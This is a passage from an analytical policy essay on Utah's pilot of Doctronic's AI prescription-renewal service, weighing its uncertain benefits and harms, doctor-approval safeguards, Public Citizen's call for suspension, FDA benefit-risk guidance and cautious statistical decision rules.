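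Without a comparison group, Doctronic's pilot is close to that second case on benefit. Monitoring users more closely can't remove self-selection, because the missing information is about people who aren't users. The pilot's stated aims don't provide that information either. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's April reply to the Medical Licensing Board, which the office also signed, described each agreement as a "controlled test to assess safety and governance practices". The state's aim at the launch, as quoted by MeriTalk SLG, was to "demonstrate that safe, well-regulated AI can improve adherence". To find out whether AI improves adherence, a pilot would need a design that could also show that it doesn't.

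Option B would collect reasons for declining, which could help the state improve the exchange of medical records but wouldn't show whether the service keeps anyone healthier.

The office could also have tested whether requiring records would make much difference. Doctronic could retrieve the records of a random sample of consenting patients after the AI had made its recommendation, and independent doctors could count how often the record would have changed that recommendation. Option A would add little if this happened in one case in 1,000, but making records compulsory would look much more attractive if it happened in one in 20. The result would be better than a guess, even though patients who consent may differ from those who refuse.

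No pilot of this size could measure the whole net benefit directly. If about 1% of patients would normally be admitted to hospital during the study, telling +5 from −3 by counting admissions would take roughly 230,000 people in each group. A realistic study would measure how many days of missed medicine the service prevents and how many unsuitable renewals it issues, then estimate the effect on health from those. The estimate would be rough, but the results could still change the office's decision.

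### The case for going ahead

A week after the memorandum, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the Board's call for suspension. It argued, reasonably, that there was little independent evidence of safety in real prescribing, and that doctors under pressure to work quickly could rubber-stamp the AI's recommendations.

But suspension can also harm people. If a service prevents two admissions per 10,000 renewals and adds no harm, a year's delay that affects 100,000 renewals leads to 20 avoidable admissions, which would also go unreported in complaints. Public Citizen didn't estimate what patients would lose, so its argument has the opposite imbalance to the state's. Suspension would also stop the pilot from producing any evidence, including the independent evidence that Public Citizen wants.

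The pilot's safeguards also provide some protection. There are limits on what the AI may renew, the state can cancel the pilot, and outside clinicians had several riskier drugs removed before the launch. In the memorandum, the office also told Doctronic to remove a clause from its terms of service saying that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to stop applying a damages cap of $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater, to AI renewals. These requirements give Doctronic more reason to prevent mistakes, because it could have to pay more for them.

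The most important safeguard is a doctor's approval before each renewal, which the later phases would give up. On 24 November 2026, the office published a draft bill with state representative Dave Shallenberger. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft counts a review as meaningful only if a clinician evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or having too little time to judge doesn't count. By that definition, neither Phase Two nor Phase Three of Doctronic's pilot would have meaningful review. The draft would still allow such systems, but only under temporary agreements with the state.

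These arguments justify a small pilot with a doctor's approval much better than they justify a large service without that approval. Limiting the number of patients also limits the harm. Even if the rate of serious harm were 6%, 250 patients would suffer about 15 serious harms, whereas 100,000 would suffer 6,000.

### How the FDA handles uncertainty

The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's pilot, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Its guidance on medical devices is still a useful model, because the agency often has to decide before it knows a product's full benefits and risks. Reviewers consider the type, size, probability and duration of each benefit, and ask similar questions about each harm. The FDA warns that a badly designed or conducted study can make results unreliable, and asks whether the people in a study resemble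 those who will use the product.

The agency may approve a device with a very small and uncertain benefit if patients have no alternative and the probable benefits still outweigh the probable risks. This exception would help an AI service less in Utah, where the office has listed several other ways to renew a prescription. But a patient with no doctor may have few alternatives, while one whose clinic answers messages within a day has a good one. An overseer could therefore accept more uncertainty for the first patient, or open a new service first to people without a regular provider.

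FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019) explains how the agency can accept less evidence before approval in return for more afterwards. It gives the hypothetical example of a breakthrough device for a condition that resists existing treatment. The device has to work for more than 70% of patients to be acceptable, and in the study it works for 74%.

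| Uncertainty accepted | Confidence that the true rate is above 70% | Patients needed before approval | Data required after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 97.5% | 535 | None specified |
| Modest | 95% | 385 | Modest study |
| High | 80% | 125 | Substantial study, using a patient registry or similar source |

The agency stresses that these figures are illustrations and that the last row would be appropriate only in rare circumstances. In all three rows, the device passes or fails based on the lower limit of its estimated success rate, not the 74% itself. The rows differ in how cautiously the agency sets that limit.

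The bargain depends on the later data arriving. The FDA notes that patients have less reason to join a study once they can get the device without joining, so it considers how likely the company is to finish the study. It can make a deadline a condition of approval and withdraw the approval if the company misses it. This is a stronger version of the provisional schemes in Germany and England. The FDA also generally plans to schedule a meeting of outside advisers for soon after the data are due, and to cancel it if there is nothing to discuss. Utah could easily copy this by choosing the date of a public review of benefits when it signs an agreement.

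The guidance also lists reasons for approval, including the benefits of earlier access and uncertainty about how well existing care works. If nobody knows how often ordinary renewals go wrong, it makes little sense to reject an AI service merely because its error rate is uncertain. But not knowing the error rate of ordinary renewals is also a reason to measure it.

### Decision rules for uncertain benefits and harms

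An overseer can apply the same caution to both sides of the calculation by using the lower limit of the estimated benefit and the upper limit of the estimated harm:

cautious net benefit = lower limit of benefit − (weight × upper limit of harm)

Suppose a study estimates that a service prevents 12 admissions per 10,000 renewals (95% interval 6 to 18) and causes 4 equally serious harms (0 to 8). The best estimate of net benefit is 12 − 4 = 8. The cautious estimate subtracts the upper limit for harm from the lower limit for benefit, giving 6 − 8 = −2, so the service fails on that estimate.

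One objection is that this rule is too strict because it assumes both estimates are far off in the unfavourable direction. If the estimates are independent, the chance of this is about one in 1,600 (2.5% × 2.5%). A single interval for the net benefit is more accurate. The two margins of error, 6 and 4, combine to √(6² + 4²) ≈ 7.2, so the interval runs from about +0.8 to +15.2 and the service passes. An overseer with good data on both benefit and harm should use this single interval.

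Neither version corrects for bias, because confidence intervals account only for random error. If harm reports catch between a fifth and a half of all harms, the evaluator first has to multiply the reported number by two to five. If the benefit comes from a pilot with no comparison group, its lower limit should usually be zero or below, whatever interval the developer reports.

A more basic objection is that caution itself leads to deaths. In the earlier example, with an even chance of +5 or −3, a cautious overseer would refuse the service and give up an average gain of 100 over a million renewals. An overseer who makes many such decisions would do more good overall by following the averages. The argument is good if the estimates are unbiased and the overseer must decide once and for all. It is weaker when the figures come from a developer with a reason to overstate them, because the true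 average may be below zero. It is also weaker when the overseer can wait, since a study that is right four times in five would raise the average gain from 100 to 170, minus whatever patients lose during the delay.

Strict rules can also block new services by requiring evidence before they have the patients needed to gather it. An overseer can avoid this by requiring more evidence as a service reaches more people. A plausible benefit, a cap on patient numbers and a doctor's approval could be enough to start. Before removing the doctor's approval or lifting the cap, the overseer could require a comparison group and active follow-up for harm. For general use, it could require the whole uncertainty interval for net benefit to be above zero, or accept a favourable average if a study with a firm deadline is still running.

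Under this approach, Doctronic could have started much as it did. It would face the stricter test when it sought to move to Phase Two, a step that now depends only on safety measures.
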